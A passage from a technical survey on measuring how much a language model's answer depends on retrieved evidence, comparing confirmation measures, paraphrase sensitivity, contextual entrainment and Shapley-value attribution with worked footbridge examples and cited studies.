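d and r make the third source look nearly worthless, although it is as reliable as the first, and Z makes the later sources look better than the first. Only l gives all three the same score, so the scores of independent sources add up to the score for all of them together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only l and the measures that rank cases in the same order satisfy both this requirement and two basic assumptions. The requirement is also another reason to add up effects in log-odds, as ContextCite does.

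Vassend makes a different argument for l in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity* (2014). Anyone who averages a score over many questions assumes that a one-unit difference means the same thing everywhere on the scale, as a degree does on a thermometer. Credences are never exact, so Vassend requires that a small error in a probability change the score by the same amount whatever the probability's value.

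Vassend counts errors in a probability p as equally small when they are proportional to p(1 − p), which shrinks near both 0 and 1. A fixed amount would not work because an error of 0.05 is small for a probability of 0.5 but enormous for one of 0.00001. Making the error proportional to p alone would treat a hypothesis with a probability of 0.01 differently from its denial, at 0.99. For equally small errors to change the score by the same amount at every p, the score's slope must be proportional to 1 / [p(1 − p)]. Integrating that slope gives log [p / (1 − p)], the log-odds, so the score must be a change in log-odds, which is l.

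This argument depends almost entirely on the choice of error. With a fixed error, the same steps lead to d, and with an error proportional to p, they lead to r. How language models work gives some support to Vassend's choice. A model calculates a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities, and adding a small amount ε to one token's raw score changes its probability by about p(1 − p)ε. But Vassend concludes only that l is the one candidate for a scale with equal units, and there may be no adequate measure of that kind.

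Examples about risk support different measures. Roche's *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure* discusses two cases from Schlesinger. In one, an inspection finds a flaw in an aircraft, which raises its chance of crashing on a given flight from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100. In the other, bad weather raises a soldier's risk of dying in a glider landing from 26% to 27%. Intuitively, the inspection is much stronger evidence of a crash than the weather is of a death. The measures l and r also score the inspection much higher, but d scores the two almost equally at 0.01, and Z scores the glider case higher (0.014 compared with 0.010).

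Roche is answering a defence of l by Glass and McCartney, who constructed a pair of cases that is harder for l. In the first, evidence raises a probability from 0.67 to 0.99, and in the second from 0.10 to 0.76. The second increase looks larger, and it is larger by both d and r. But the likelihood ratio is 38 in the first case and 28.5 in the second, so l ranks the first higher. Roche sets out four ways to define "increase in probability" precisely and argues that l is inadequate on all of them. If Roche is right, l measures how well the evidence discriminates between a hypothesis and its denial, which is worth knowing, but not how far the probability rose.

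l also has no upper limit, which creates a practical difficulty. If a researcher estimates a probability by asking a model the same question 100 times, and the model answers "1931" every time, the estimated log-odds are infinite.

### The case for Z, and against it

Crupi and colleagues arrived at Z by treating confirmation as an extension of ordinary logic. In logic, a proof's validity doesn't depend on how plausible its conclusion was beforehand. So evidence that proves a hypothesis should always score higher than evidence that doesn't. The difference measure breaks this rule, because proof of a hypothesis that was already 90% probable scores 0.10, while the inconclusive evidence in case A scores 0.88. Crupi and colleagues took seven measures that break the rule, including d, r and s, and divided each by the value it takes when the evidence proves or refutes the hypothesis. All seven gave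 the same formula, Z. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure already followed the rule.

To separate Z from that measure, Crupi and colleagues considered swapping the evidence and the hypothesis. Drawing a jack from a pack of cards proves that the card is a face card, but drawing a face card only raises the probability of a jack from 1/13 to 1/3. The first should count as stronger support, but both have an r of 1.47. Refutation works equally in both directions, because no card is both an ace and a face card. Crupi and colleagues argue that this symmetry should hold even when the evidence is slightly unreliable. Suppose one machine reports whether a card is an ace, another reports whether it is a face card, and each is right 95% of the time. A positive report from either machine makes a positive report from the other less likely. Z is −0.47 in both directions, while l is −0.78 in one direction and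 −0.69 in the other.

Z also matched human judgment well. In one experiment, 26 people watched ten balls drawn from an urn and judged how strongly each draw supported each of two hypotheses about which urn it was. Their judgments correlated with Z at an average of 0.76 for one hypothesis and 0.78 for the other. The average correlations were 0.74 and 0.75 for Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, 0.57 and 0.59 for d, and 0.49 and 0.51 for the probability of the hypothesis after the draw. People apparently distinguished the effect of new evidence from how probable the hypothesis had become. Z's lead over Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure was too small to be reliable for one of the hypotheses, and a single task with two urns gives little basis for conclusions about other kinds of evidence.

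Z is weakest when evidence lowers a probability, because its formula then reduces to P(h | e) / P(h) − 1, which ranks cases in the same order as r and so has the same problem with irrelevant additions. Suppose evidence lowers the probability of 1931 from 0.5 to 0.1. If the claim about the left-handed architect is added, the probability falls from 0.25 to 0.05, and Z is −0.8 in both cases. Brössel notes that Z discounts irrelevant additions when evidence confirms a hypothesis but not when it disconfirms one, a mismatch that none of the other eight measures has. A defender could reply that evidence against the year counts equally against any statement that includes the year. Fitelson, who favours l, has since made a separate case against Z in *A Problem for Confirmation Measure Z* (2021).

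For language models, Z has the further drawback that a small change in the second probability can move the score a lot when the first is already high. The footbridge model that remembers the year goes from 0.95 to 0.98, so its Z is 0.60. Z seems more useful here than the likelihood gap of 0.03, because it shows that the passage removed most of the remaining doubt. But Z would have been 0.40 if the second probability had been 0.97, and 0.80 if it had been 0.99. A slightly different prompt could change that probability by one percentage point, which would move Z by 0.20, a tenth of the whole scale from −1 to 1.

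Perhaps there is no single right measure. Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, present the view that different measures suit different questions. Their example is Ellen, a randomly chosen resident of a town with 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists. Learning either that Ellen is a Baptist or that she is a Catholic raises the probability that she isn't a Buddhist from 0.992 to 1, so d, r, l and Z are the same in both cases. But s is 0.80 for "Baptist" and 0.008 for "Catholic", because if Ellen turned out not to be a Baptist, she would probably be a Buddhist, whereas learning that she isn't a Catholic would barely change the probability.

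This view suits AI evaluation, where people also ask different questions. l is a good choice for a researcher who wants to add up the effects of several passages, while d is better for one who wants to know how often the printed answer would change. Publishing the probabilities with and without the evidence would let readers calculate d, r, l or Z.

### From confirmation measures to AI scores

Several AI scores are confirmation measures if we treat the answer as the hypothesis and the question as background knowledge. We derived the matches in the table from the formulas, and they are not findings of the papers that introduced the scores.

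| AI score | Matching measure |
|---|---|
| Likelihood gap, and the necessity score in SelfCite | r |
| ConSens, for a one-word answer | Same order as r |
| Comprehensiveness in ERASER, and the simplest targeted persuasion score | d |
| Change in log-odds when evidence is removed | l, if the model's probabilities are coherent |

For a single-word answer, perplexity is one divided by probability, so the ConSens score becomes [P(a | q, e) − P(a | q)] / [P(a | q, e) + P(a | q)]. This formula compresses the ratio of the answer's probabilities with and without the evidence in the same way that Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure compresses the likelihood ratio.

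No score in the table matches s. Removing a passage shows what a model answers without the passage's information, but s requires the model's answer on the assumption that the passage is false. To measure s, an experimenter would have to put a denial of the passage into the input.

The likelihood gap r and the change in log-odds l are often nearly equal for long answers, because the exact wording of a long answer is usually improbable with or without the evidence. The two measures differ by log [(1 − P(a | q)) / (1 − P(a | q, e))], which is close to zero when both probabilities are small, as in case C. The choice between them matters most for short answers that the model is almost sure of, such as a year.

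### Are a model's probabilities coherent?

The match between log-odds and l depends on an assumption. The definition of l compares P(e | h) with P(e | ¬h), but an ablation experiment measures neither of these. It measures the probability of the answer in two runs. Bayes' theorem connects the two only if the probability with the passage is the earlier probability conditioned on that passage:

P(a | q, e) = P(a | q) × P(e | q, a) / P(e | q)

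An ideal Bayesian reasoner satisfies this equation, but a language model need not. The model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, and the two runs use different strings, since the year follows the question alone in one run and the question plus a passage in the other. Each run gives a valid probability distribution over the next token, but nothing in the model's design guarantees that the two distributions satisfy the equation.

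An experimenter could test this by measuring the probability the model gives the passage. For the footbridge model with no memories of the bridge, the probability of "1931" rises from 0.02 to 0.98. If the model is coherent, the passage should be 49 times as probable after the question and the answer "1931" as after the question alone. If the ratio were 5 or 500, the change in log-odds would still describe how the answer's probability changed, but it would not equal the l implied by the model's probabilities for the passage.

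Coherence also requires the no-evidence probability to be a weighted average of the probabilities the model would assign after each passage it might receive. Du and colleagues build this requirement into their formal definition of the persuasion score, but running the model without a passage does not guarantee a probability equal to that average.

Yeh and Li's trivia experiment suggests that treating a model's output probabilities as its degrees of belief can be badly wrong. An unrelated document made their instruction-trained model decline nearly every question that it could otherwise answer. An ideal reasoner wouldn't doubt a fact after reading about something else. The document may not have changed what the model would treat as true either, since the probability that a model prints "1931" can fall without any such change.

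Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether evidence changes models' confidence in the direction Bayesian rules require. Confirming evidence should raise confidence, disconfirming evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions, trivia and mathematical word problems, with either the original supporting text or an altered version of it. They measured confidence by asking the model to state it, by using token probabilities, and by sampling repeated answers. The table shows stated confidence and accuracy on the science questions.

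| Evidence | GPT-3.5 confidence (%) | GPT-3.5 accuracy (%) | GPT-4o confidence (%) | GPT-4o accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 67.0 | 92.5 | 73.0 |
| Original text | 94.3 | 84.1 | 98.6 | 91.5 |
| About half of its sentences | 92.8 | 77.0 | 94.8 | 82.0 |
| Original text plus conflicting sentences | 94.5 | 84.7 | 97.7 | 90.5 |
| Conflicting sentences only | 82.7 | 57.2 | 87.5 | 67.5 |
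| Text for another question | 71.4 | 53.0 | 86.1 | 70.0 |
| Right answer, reached by guesswork or vague memory | 83.5 | 85.4 | 90.2 | 88.0 |

Confirming evidence raised the models' confidence, as the rule requires, on all three kinds of question and all three measures of confidence. The models followed the other rules less well. Conflicting text usually lowered confidence, but the fall was statistically significant only for GPT-4o's stated confidence. Irrelevant text should have made no difference, but it lowered stated confidence. Text from the same field did more harm than text from a completely different subject, so the models may have partly mistaken it for relevant evidence.

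Kim and colleagues also varied how strong the evidence was, for example by attributing it to a respected source or to an anonymous post. Stronger evidence raised the models' stated confidence and the consistency of their repeated answers, but it did not reliably raise token probabilities. The likelihood gap is calculated from token probabilities, so it may barely differ between a careful experiment and a rumour that state the same answer.

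The study is limited as a test of disconfirmation because it measured the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and that answer could change. On the mathematical problems, conflicting text raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 74.0% to 93.1% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. The model may have dropped its old answer and become confident in the one the text suggested, so the result does not establish that it failed to respond to contrary evidence. A proper test would track the probability of one fixed answer throughout.

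The study also does not settle whether log-odds changes equal l. Kim and colleagues checked the direction in which confidence moved, not whether the size of the change fitted Bayes' theorem. They deliberately took conditional probabilities as basic instead of deriving them from the usual ratio formula. Both models are old by current standards, so newer ones may respond differently.

### Does movement show support?

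Confirmation is always relative to a set of probabilities, as Hájek and Joyce emphasise, and those probabilities encode background knowledge. When philosophers use l to measure how well an observation supports a theory, they assume the probabilities of a rational person with that knowledge. When a researcher uses a language model's probabilities in the same formula, the result measures how far the evidence moved the model. It shows good support only to the extent that the model's probabilities were reasonable before the evidence and changed reasonably in response to it.

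The passage that says only that the council first discussed the footbridge in 1931 doesn't really support 1931 as the opening year. If it still raised a model's probability for that year from 0.02 to 0.90, as in case A, l would be 6.09. Even a perfectly coherent model could produce this result if it started with an oddly high probability that a council opens a bridge in the year it first discusses it.

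Bayesians disagree about such a case. Permissive Bayesians require only that credences obey the laws of probability, so they could say that the passage supports 1931 relative to the model's other beliefs. Impermissive Bayesians hold that rationality also limits which beliefs one may start with, so they could reject the odd belief about councils. Readers deciding whether to trust the answer need the stricter standard because they don't share the model's starting beliefs.

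The last row of Kim and colleagues' table gives a real example of evidence that moved a model's answers without supporting them well. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 73% to 88% when it read explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. The explanations clearly influenced its answers, but a guess is a poor reason to accept an answer, even when the guess is right.

A passage can also support an answer without raising its probability much. If the model already learned the year in training, a passage that states the year supports the answer "1931" just as well, but that answer's probability was already high. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of old evidence.

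Movement can still be a useful sign of support if a model usually responds sensibly to what it reads. PMI-Faith's close agreement with human annotators suggests that this condition held fairly well for the older chatbot responses in that test. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so researchers would need to check it again for other models and texts.

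## What happens when the answer or the evidence is reworded?

A likelihood score is calculated for one exact string of words, although dependence concerns the meaning of the answer. The string's probability reflects both how likely the model's output is to include a fact and how likely that fact is to appear in that wording. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) separates the probability of a message from the probability of its wording with an example. "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are equally grammatical, but people have more reason to write about one moon than about several, so the first string should be more probable.

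Suppose someone asks when the footbridge opened, and the passage reads "The footbridge was inaugurated in 1931". A model could give the year in either of two sentences:

| Answer | Probability without the passage | Probability with the passage | Likelihood gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was inaugurated in 1931" | 0.01 | 0.80 | 4.38 |
| "It opened in 1931" | 0.03 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Either sentence | 0.04 | 0.90 | 3.11 |

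Both sentences state the same fact, yet the passage made the first 80 times as probable and the second only 3.3 times as probable. The combined ratio, 22.5, is an average of the two, weighted by each sentence's probability without the passage.

A faithful paraphrase can even score below zero. If the passage had raised the first sentence to 0.89 and lowered the second to 0.01, the second would have a gap of −1.10, even though the combined gap would still be 3.11.

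### Rewording the answer

If rewording leaves a fact unchanged, a measure of dependence on that fact should stay the same. The likelihood gap, ConSens, leave-one-out scores and the SelfCite reward all change, because each scores a fixed string. Switching to another confirmation measure doesn't help. The difference measure d is 0.79 for the first sentence and 0.07 for the second.

Counterfactual substitution is much less sensitive to wording, because a program only has to find the year in the new answer. But the program that Abbas and colleagues used once matched "1982" inside "1982-83", and it could misread "4,000" as 000. Errors in finding and replacing values affected 25 of the 426 decided answers from Qwen2.5-7B, but excluding them only lowered the rate of answering from memory from 8.2% to 8.0%.

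Researchers first studied the problem in multiple-choice tests. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described how different wordings of one idea compete for a limited amount of probability. In its main example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. Similarly, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A.".

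To fix this, they divided each option's probability by its probability after a short generic prompt, such as "the answer is:". This is the likelihood gap with the question treated as the evidence. On a set of common-sense questions, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7%. The method has since become less useful. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found that it generally lowered accuracy in models that did better when the prompt listed the options.

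The likelihood gap also divides by a baseline, but this corrects for only some surface-form competition. It cancels any preference for a wording that the model has both with and without the passage. If the model had remained three times as likely to write "opened" as "was inaugurated", the two sentences would have risen to 0.675 and 0.225, and both gaps would be 3.11. But the passage changed the preference by using one of the two words, and a run without the passage can't correct for that.

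There may also be wordings that nobody thought to list. Wiegreffe and colleagues showed that the total probability of these unlisted wordings is at most 1 minus that of the listed answers. With the passage, the two listed sentences have a total probability of 0.90, so the model's probability of stating 1931 in some form is between 0.90 and 1. Without the passage, their total is 0.04, so the range is 0.04 to 1. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the run without the passage.

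Some scores still depend on a single wording of the answer. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) scores retrieved documents by how probable they make the correct answer. When an answer has several accepted versions, the method uses the one with the fewest tokens. This makes the score repeatable, but a document that uses a longer version of a name could receive too little credit.

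Checks of whether evidence supports an answer should also ignore rewording, but they often don't. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five automatic factuality checkers on 11 datasets and found them biased against heavily paraphrased text. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) compared how such checkers respond to factual corrections and to harmless rewording. Only one checker, which used ChatGPT as the judge, consistently distinguished between the two.

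### Words copied from the passage

An answer can also score high just because it shares words with the passage. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put short texts before factual questions and measured individual token probabilities in five models. When "Japan is in Asia" came first, the models gave "Asia" a higher probability as the answer to which continent Greece is in. Even a single random word, such as "Promotion", became a more probable answer once it had appeared in the input. The researchers call this effect contextual entrainment.

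The effect is large on a logarithmic scale. The copied tokens typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, which could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. That is a likelihood gap of 2.3 to 4.6, similar to the 3.89 for the passage that gave the footbridge's opening year. The difference measure d would be close to zero for most of these increases. For example, d is only 0.00099 for a rise from 0.00001 to 0.001.

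Evidence can also make a correct answer more probable just by sharing the question's topic. When Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top answers included "love" and "football". When a sentence about the main language of Russia came before the prompt, "Spanish" and related words replaced them. The added sentence shows that the answer should be the name of a language, though it contains no information about Argentina.

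Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences. They tested 26 models from seven families, using the likelihood gap averaged over tokens. In their example, putting "Paris is part of France" in the input makes that sentence more probable as a reply to "Which country is Tokyo in?". False statements such as "Tokyo is part of France" also became more probable. The effect was weaker in larger models, but the context had more influence on the probability of replies that did not appear in it.

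In these cases, the passage changes the probabilities through the words it contains rather than by answering the question, so it would be a mistake to read the change as dependence on a stated fact. An experimenter can estimate the effect with a control passage that contains the same words but doesn't answer the question, such as "The council repainted the footbridge in 1931". If the gap for "1931" were 3.89 with the real passage and 1.50 with the control, about 2.39 would come from the statement about the opening. The control is imperfect because a model might mistake the year of the repainting for the year of the opening.

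The ConSens test with deleted sentences similarly controlled for topic. Vankov and colleagues obtained widely varying scores after the deletion, and the shortest range containing 90% of them ran from −0.63 to 1. Some answers therefore scored about as high without the crucial sentences as with them. Shared vocabulary could explain this, but the remaining sentences may also have held clues.

Copying can also hide errors. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, adding random sentences from the source to an inaccurate summary raised most checkers' scores, often by at least as much as correcting the summary did. A likelihood gap summed over tokens has the same weakness. If an answer gives the wrong year and then copies a sentence about the ironwork, the copied sentence can raise the total by more than the error lowers it.

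### Rewording the evidence

If the passage changes from "was inaugurated in 1931" to "opened in 1931", it supports the year just as well, but the answer that scored higher can now score lower. Suppose the new wording changes the probabilities with the passage to 0.10 for the first sentence and 0.80 for the second. The first sentence's gap falls from 4.38 to 2.30, and the second's rises from 1.20 to 3.28. The combined gap is still 3.11.

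Dependence can change when the passage is reworded, because it is a property of the model. A model might find the year in a plain sentence but miss it in a convoluted one. If the two answers had a combined probability of only 0.30 with the convoluted version, the combined gap would fall to 2.01, reflecting a real difference in how the model used the passage. A further check would be to change the year in both versions. The model should report the altered year less often when given the convoluted one.

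Few experiments have measured how paraphrasing changes the ranking of pieces of evidence. One of them, reported in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), tested a method that scores how much each turn of a conversation contributed to an unsafe reply. The researchers paraphrased only the user's turns. The average rank correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.419, where 1 would mean the same order. Yet the rate at which the method flagged turns in conversations with no marked evidence hardly changed (26.6% before and 27.0% after). The evidence that ranks highest can therefore change a lot even when the error rate is stable. It is not yet known whether rankings of retrieved passages are equally unstable.

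### Rewording the instruction

A new instruction can't change how well the evidence supports an answer, but it can change how much the answer should depend on that evidence. A model should respond differently to "Use only the passage" and "use your own knowledge" because they are different requests. "When did the footbridge open?" and "In what year did the footbridge open?" are the same request, so the combined gap and the result of a substitution test should be the same for both.

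Models often don't meet this standard. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 prompts for classifying the sentiment of short texts. The largest GPT-3 model had an average accuracy of 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 percentage points across the prompts. Dividing by a baseline raised the average to 74.8%, but the standard deviation was still 14.0. For a smaller version, the standard deviation rose from 9.0 to 15.7. These models are old, and newer ones may vary less, but the results show that a baseline does not by itself remove sensitivity to the prompt.

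An instruction can also reduce surface-form competition. If the prompt says "Reply with the four-digit year only", nearly all the probability for 1931 should go to one string. Wiegreffe and colleagues got a similar effect by listing the options in the prompt and adding two worked examples. With that prompt, this competition could have changed at most 5% of the choices made by models trained to follow instructions.

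For measuring dependence, asking for a format is better than listing options, because a list would show the model 1931 even in the run without evidence. Both methods have the drawback that the experimenter no longer scores the answer the user received. The new format can also change how well a model performs. Some models without instruction training became less accurate when they saw the options.

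### Grouping answers by meaning

The most direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of all answers with the same meaning before comparing the two runs. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SePer*, do this in four steps:

1. A program samples ten answers from the model without the passage and records their probabilities.
2. An entailment checker compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "1931" implies "the early 1930s", but the reverse is false, so these stay apart.
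3. The program adds up the probabilities in the group that matches a reference answer.
4. It repeats the process with the passage and subtracts the first total from the second.

The result is the difference measure d, applied to meanings instead of strings. A second version doesn't group the answers and instead weights each one by how strongly it implies the reference answer. SePer uses the correct answer as the reference because it is meant to measure how useful a passage is. An experimenter measuring dependence would instead use the answer the model gave.

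Dai and colleagues compared the scores with labels based on human annotation, and the table shows the correlations. On the first three datasets in the table, a passage counted as useful if annotators had marked it as relevant to the answer. HotpotQA questions need several passages, so each relevant passage received an equal share of the credit.

| Score | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | SQuAD | HotpotQA |
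|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the correct answer | 0.454 | 0.197 | 0.422 | 0.392 |
| Words shared with the correct answer (ROUGE) | 0.691 | 0.443 | 0.808 | 0.578 |
| SePer, weighted version | 0.769 | 0.533 | 0.905 | 0.660 |

Scoring by meaning was far better than requiring an exact match, but only moderately better than counting shared words. On the first three datasets, the researchers also removed questions the model could already answer, which are the hardest cases for measuring dependence.

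The method needs 20 sampled answers and an entailment checker, whereas the likelihood gap needs only two scoring runs. Ten samples per run were enough for SePer's purpose, since using 20 per run improved the correlations by less than 1%, but ten are too few to estimate a ratio. In the footbridge example, the model states 1931 with a probability of 0.04 without the passage, so there is a 66% chance that none of ten answers will contain it. The estimated probability is then zero, which changes the difference only from 0.86 to 0.90 but makes the likelihood gap infinite.

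In one version of their targeted persuasion score, Nguyen and colleagues base the distance between two answers on how similar their meanings are, instead of sorting answers into strict groups. "It opened in 1931" and "It was inaugurated in 1931" should be close together, but "It opened in 1932" may be close to both. For free text, they suggest first grouping answers by meaning, which again requires a reliable way to group them.

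### Averaging over paraphrases

Another remedy is to repeat the measurement with several wordings and average the results. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) does this to estimate whether a claim is true. It compares the claim's likelihood after a prompt that describes a factual statement with its likelihood after one that describes a non-factual statement, and averages over five paraphrased pairs of prompts. Averaging raised the AUROC from 0.673 with a single pair to 0.689, a small gain given standard errors of about 0.014. Comparing two prompts made a larger difference, since the better of the two likelihoods alone reached only 0.631.

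They attribute this to the cancellation of errors common to both runs. For example, an unusual word in the claim lowers its likelihood after either prompt. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive an upper limit on how far the resulting confidence can be from the true frequencies. This limit is proportional to √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two errors, so with a correlation of 0.9 it is about a third of what it would be for unrelated errors. The likelihood gap cancels a general preference for common words for the same reason, but it doesn't cancel the effect of copying, which is present only in the run with the passage.

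Srey and colleagues were testing truth, but an experimenter measuring dependence could average over versions of the passage and the instruction in the same way. Five versions of the passage and three of the instruction would require 15 runs with the passage and three without it, instead of two runs in total. Someone would also have to check that every version preserves the fact. The range of scores would be worth publishing alongside the average, because a wide range would show that the result depends heavily on wording.

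Averaging works less well for different wordings of the answer, because a simple average leaves out how often the model would use each sentence. The average of 4.38 and 1.20 is therefore 2.79, while the combined gap is 3.11.

### Scoring only the year

The cheapest remedy is to score only the words that carry the disputed fact. To see why this works, split each footbridge answer into its opening words and the year. The following probabilities would produce the totals in the first example:

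| Part of the answer | Without the passage | With the passage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was inaugurated in" | 0.20 | 0.84 | 1.44 |
| "1931" after those words | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| "It opened in" | 0.60 | 0.11 | −1.74 |
| "1931" after those words | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.94 |

The whole difference between the two answers comes from their opening words, because the year has the same gap in both. The two parts won't separate so neatly in a real model, where the opening words can affect the probability of the year.

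ConSens leaves out words that appear in the question, but it would still count "inaugurated", which appears only in the passage, so its score would still vary with the wording. Scoring only the year avoids this, but finding the words to score is much harder for an explanation of several sentences than for a date. Copying can also still affect the score, because a passage that mentions 1931 only as the year of the repainting can raise the probability of "1931" in the answer.

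## What happens when the same fact appears more than once?

Removing one passage at a time makes two passages that state the same fact both look useless, because the other passage still supplies it. This happens with the town history and the plaque, which both give the year the footbridge opened. When an answer needs two passages together, the same test overstates their combined effect, because removing either one eliminates nearly all of that effect and the test counts the loss twice.

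### Copies and passages that need each other

The history and the plaque are copies. Of the two Mill Bridge passages, one names the footbridge and the other gives its date. The probability of "1931" might be as follows for each pair.

| Passages in the input | Two copies | Two passages needed together |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Only one (either) | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

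Leave-one-out compares the first two rows. It gives each copy a score of 0.01, although removing both copies lowers the probability by 0.90. When two passages are needed together, it gives each a score of 0.80, for a total of 1.60, although removing both lowers the probability by only 0.85.

Switching to log-odds doesn't solve the problem. Removing one copy lowers the log-odds by 0.19, out of a total effect of 5.89. Removing one of the two passages that are needed together lowers them by 4.39 out of 5.14, so the two passages' scores again add up to more than the total effect.

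Measures that compare all of the evidence with none of it, such as the likelihood gap, avoid both errors but don't show which passages mattered. The overall effect can still serve as a check on leave-one-out scores. If the scores add up to far less than the overall effect, the evidence probably contains copies. If they add up to far more, some passages probably depend on each other for their effect. The two errors can cancel out when there are many passages, so matching totals don't rule out either error.

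### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain among the players of a game, and researchers now use it to divide an effect among passages. A passage's Shapley value is how much adding it raises the answer's probability, averaged over all possible orders of adding the passages one at a time to an empty input.

With two copies, adding the first raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.94, and adding the second raises it from 0.94 to 0.95. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each gets the average of 0.89 and 0.01, which is 0.45. For the passages needed together, the contributions are 0.05 and 0.80, so each gets 0.425. In both cases, the two scores add up to the total effect.

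For n passages, let v(S) be the answer's probability when only the passages in the set S are in the input. The Shapley value of passage i is:

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of passages in S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those passages arrive before i. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, list four conditions that only this formula meets:

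- The scores add up to the whole effect.
- Two passages that always make the same difference get the same score.
- A passage that never makes a difference gets zero.
- If v is the sum of two measures of value, the scores are the sums of the scores for each.

The Shapley value has its own blind spot. It gives almost the same scores in the two examples (0.45 and 0.425), although one copy can replace the other and the Mill Bridge passages can't replace each other. An interaction score separates the two cases:

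interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

The score is −0.88 for the copies and 0.75 for the passages needed together. A negative score means the passages overlap, and a positive one means they work better together than apart.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computing. Ten passages have 1,024 possible combinations, and 20 have over a million, so researchers usually sample some of the orders in which passages can be added. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents, and that documents retrieved for a single query tend to overlap.

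ContextCite removes sentences at random and fits a weight for each sentence to the results. With only two copies, and before its penalty on large weights, it would give the same answer as the Shapley value, assigning each copy 2.94, half of the total effect of 5.89 in log-odds. With more copies, the two methods give different answers. If any one of five copies is enough to produce the full effect, a copy makes a difference only when the other four are missing, which happens in 1 of every 16 random selections. The five ContextCite weights then add up to only 5/16 of the total effect. With ten copies, the weights add up to about 2% of it.

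### Overdetermination

Philosophers call the problem of two copies overdetermination. On a simple account of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose two people throw stones at a window, and both stones hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If either stone had missed, the other would still have broken the window. By the simple account, then, neither throw caused the window to break, even though nothing else caused it.

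One response is to treat the two throws together as the cause, which corresponds to removing both passages. Another is to ask whether one stone would have mattered if nobody had thrown the other, which corresponds to removing the history when the plaque is gone. The Shapley value averages the effect of removing the history when the plaque is gone and the effect of removing it when the plaque is still there.

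In a related case called preemption, one stone breaks the window and the other then flies through the empty frame. Removing one throw or both gives the same results as before, but only one stone did the damage. A model could likewise take the year from the history and make no use of the plaque, so removing passages can't show which one it used. Changing the year in the history alone wouldn't settle it either, because the two passages would then conflict.

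Overdetermination also causes problems when researchers use leave-one-out to check a model's own report of which documents influenced it. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, asked Llama-3.1-70B which of several documents would most alter its decision if removed. Its choice matched the leave-one-out result on only 26% of 200 questions. Naphade concludes that models can't reliably report which documents influenced them. But if several documents make the same argument, their leave-one-out scores may all be close to zero, and small random differences could decide which one ranks first. Some of the mismatches may therefore be errors in the leave-one-out result rather than in the model's report.

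### How often do documents repeat a fact?

Yuan and colleagues looked for repeated facts in MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long PDFs with charts and tables. The benchmark's creators had marked the pages that contain each answer. Yuan and colleagues searched the rest of each document for strict copies, meaning other places that state the same value for the same thing. They found at least one for 30 of 154 test questions (19.5%, 95% interval 14.0–26.4%).

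In one report, a chart on page 7 shows that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The text on the same page repeats the figure, and so do a chart and a sentence on page 34. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 9 of 17 questions had one. For 16 of the 30 questions, a copy was in a different form from the original, typically a sentence restating a value from a chart. A search for identical text would miss many of these.

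The true rate may be higher because Claude, which labelled the questions, missed some copies. Two people independently checked 30 of the questions. They confirmed all 15 that Claude had labelled as having copies, but both also found copies in 2 of the 15 it had labelled as having none. Correcting for such misses gives a rate of 30–33%, though a correction based on 15 questions is very imprecise. A smaller sample of 54 questions, which the researchers used to develop their method, had a rate of 42.6%.

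When a fact appears more than once, a correct citation can be counted as an error. In a second benchmark, MMDocRAG, models choose which of 15 retrieved passages and images to cite, and their choices are scored against the marked items. In 28.1% of 196 questions, an unmarked item alone was enough to establish a required fact. When Yuan and colleagues gave credit for copies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th among 91 systems, and a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for the task rose from 20th to 4th. The original score had favoured systems that cited every copy over those that cited one sufficient source. Tests that compare ARC-JSD and similar methods with marked sentences could have the same flaw.

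### What happens when an experimenter hides every copy?

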